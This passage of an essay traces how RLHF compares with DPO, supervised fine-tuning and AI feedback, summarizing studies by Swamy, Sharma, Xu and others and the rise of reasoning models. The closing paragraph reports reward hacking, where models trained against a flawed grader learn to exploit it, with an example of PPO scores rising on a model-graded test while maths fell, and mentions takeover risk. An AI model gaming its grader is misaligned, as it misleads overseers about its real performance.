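3. But $e^{\hat{r}} = \hat{\pi}$, so the second stage just returns the policy that was already inside the reward.

Fitting $\hat{\pi}$ directly to the comparisons would have found it in one step. The same reasoning makes RLHF and DPO equivalent when the starting model is put back in, provided the network can represent the best policy. This holds for any amount of data. Swamy and colleagues also consider SPIN, which treats human demonstrations as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. In SPIN's simplest form, the average update is identical to that of SFT, because the model's own samples contribute nothing on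 average without a judge to score them, just as a constant reward has no effect on average.

The experimental results did not match the theory. The team used OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained every model with the DPO loss, so that no difference could come from the optimizer. For offline DPO, the team trained directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, it first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. It then sampled 25 summaries of each post, scored them, and ran DPO on pairs of the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results.

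Online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the human data. Both versions trained for the same number of steps. A second pass through the human comparisons did not close the gap, but a round of online DPO on a finished DPO model improved that model further without new human judgments.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

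- **Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find.** They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, and the results hardly changed.
- **Reward models might benefit more from varied data.** They built a narrow dataset of the supervised model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline model.
- **The KL penalty might work better online.** Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained.
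- **Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did pick better summaries in best-of-n. But they were also more accurate on new comparisons of the familiar kind, so the explanation had to start earlier.

Their own explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing. In their maze example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without going through a wall, which it can learn from a few examples, while a guide has to know the right turn at every junction. A limited number of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good guide. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge to work out the turns, which takes computation but no more human data. DPO trains the guide itself, so it has to learn the turns directly from the comparisons.

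Reward models much smaller than the summarizer chose its best summaries about as well as ones of equal size, which supports this explanation because the judging must have been fairly simple. The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning, online DPO gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human summary. Judging is then as hard as writing, because a judge has to know that summary to apply the score, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The score could still have improved, since another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

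Swamy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that they tried and failed to refute, which seems right. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve, and all the experiments use one task. But the hypothesis explains more of the evidence than its rivals do. It is also a statistical version of Leike and colleagues' 2018 assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's group had a good reason to train a separate reward model, even though nobody had yet shown that doing so would beat a direct fit to the same data.

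The experiments provide no such evidence for PPO, because the team did not use it. They provide only partial evidence for continuous sampling, because each online round drew its samples before training began. This procedure resembles filtered fine-tuning with the worst answer added as a negative example, and OpenAI could have run it in 2022.

### A stronger teacher

Better demonstrations can sometimes improve a model as much as training on preferences does. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a recipe then popular for open models, in which a stronger model replaces the human labelers. Developers first ran SFT on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained the model on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage usually produced large gains. Three of the paper's six authors had helped invent DPO,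 the method used in that stage, so they had no obvious reason to play it down.

The researchers noticed that GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5, so the second stage might have helped just by bringing in a better teacher, whatever the method. To test this, they had GPT-4 write answers to the same prompts and trained models on those answers with SFT alone. The resulting models matched or beat the two-stage models for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The test even favoured the feedback models, because GPT-4 graded the final answers with the same instructions it had used to choose between the training pairs.

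Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improves the student, but copying the teacher works better because the student almost never produces an excellent answer for a judge to pick.

They also swapped two models' preference data, which directly tests whether a model needs to learn from its own samples.

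| Model in training | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The percentages show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one from text-davinci-003. Whose answers a model learned from hardly mattered here. Both models did slightly better with Mistral's, by a margin that was small compared with the gap between the models. However, each pair also included an answer from the teacher, and DPO made only one pass over a fixed dataset, so this is a weaker test of on-policy data than those by Xu and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues.

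Some of InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over its supervised baseline may have been a data effect of this kind. But Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people may write short or careless answers but prefer long ones from a model. An AI system, by contrast, may need more computation to read two long answers than to write one.

Imitating a better model is an excellent way to catch up with it, but the better model has to exist first, and OpenAI had no GPT-4 to copy in 2022. OpenAI used RLHF when it built GPT-4, so a student model that imitates GPT-4's answers gets some of the benefit of reinforcement learning indirectly.

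### What the reasoning models vindicate

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 four months later. Both companies trained their models with reinforcement learning on fresh samples. As of August 2026, the online text of Lambert's RLHF Book divides the training of an assistant into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, where RLHF still dominates, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third has quickly become a standard way to improve models at maths and programming. This does not by itself show that OpenAI had been right about reinforcement learning since 2017.

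Reasoning models use a different kind of reward, however. As Lambert points out, a reward model has to score an explanation of opportunity cost on its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. For a maths problem, a short program can give a positive reward if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reasoning models therefore don't need a learned reward for such tasks, even though it was the part of RLHF with the best evidence behind it in 2022. They do need fresh samples, for which the evidence was then weak. The program is also much harder to exploit than a reward model, so a laboratory can train against it for far longer before the score becomes meaningless.

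Xu and colleagues saw a small example of this in their programming experiments, where the reward came from running the code against tests. On the easiest APPS problems, PPO did not improve a model with 7 billion parameters, but it added 2.7 points at 13 billion and 5.8 at 34 billion. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning mainly helps models that are already nearly right. OpenAI's early investment may have succeeded because the models got better, and not because the method was the best one for the models of 2019 or 2022. Even on reasoning tasks, PPO's own advantage is doubtful, since training only on a model's correct answers has been competitive with it.

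OpenAI did keep some useful expertise. Nair had been an intern on its robotics team in 2017 and came back in September 2022 to work on code. He said people at the company were convinced that reinforcement learning was the way to general intelligence. The company's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300. He thought roboticists did well with language models because they were used to looking at a lot of data and getting difficult systems to work. These habits are valuable but not specific to PPO, and a group that had spent five years on filtered fine-tuning would have needed them too.

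DeepSeek's progress makes it hard to argue that this history was necessary. None of the founders of OpenAI's human feedback work had built DeepSeek's team, and its first chat models, in January 2024, used DPO. Within about a year, it had developed GRPO and trained a reasoning model that rivaled o1. However, DeepSeek started from PPO, which OpenAI had published, and by the time it released R1 it knew from o1 that the approach could work. OpenAI's experience therefore probably gave it a lead of several months, which is very valuable to a company but does not show that other laboratories were wrong to start with simpler methods.

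It is also unclear how much we can infer about ordinary assistants from success on checkable tasks. Nair called reinforcement learning a "weird funny tool" that can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on but improves it little at others. He said if someone had told him in 2022 that a model would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, he would have assumed AI was solved. When a model did win gold, most programming jobs still needed people. InstructGPT's customers wanted emails, summaries and advice, which no program can check.

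The success of this training has also made its main drawback more pressing. Christiano has warned publicly of a substantial risk of an AI takeover, and one worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to exploit flaws in the grading. Training against a flawed grader for months gives a model many chances to do this. Ivison and colleagues had seen a mild form of the problem in 2024. When they continued PPO for longer, scores on a test graded by another language model kept rising, while scores in maths and in following exact instructions fell.
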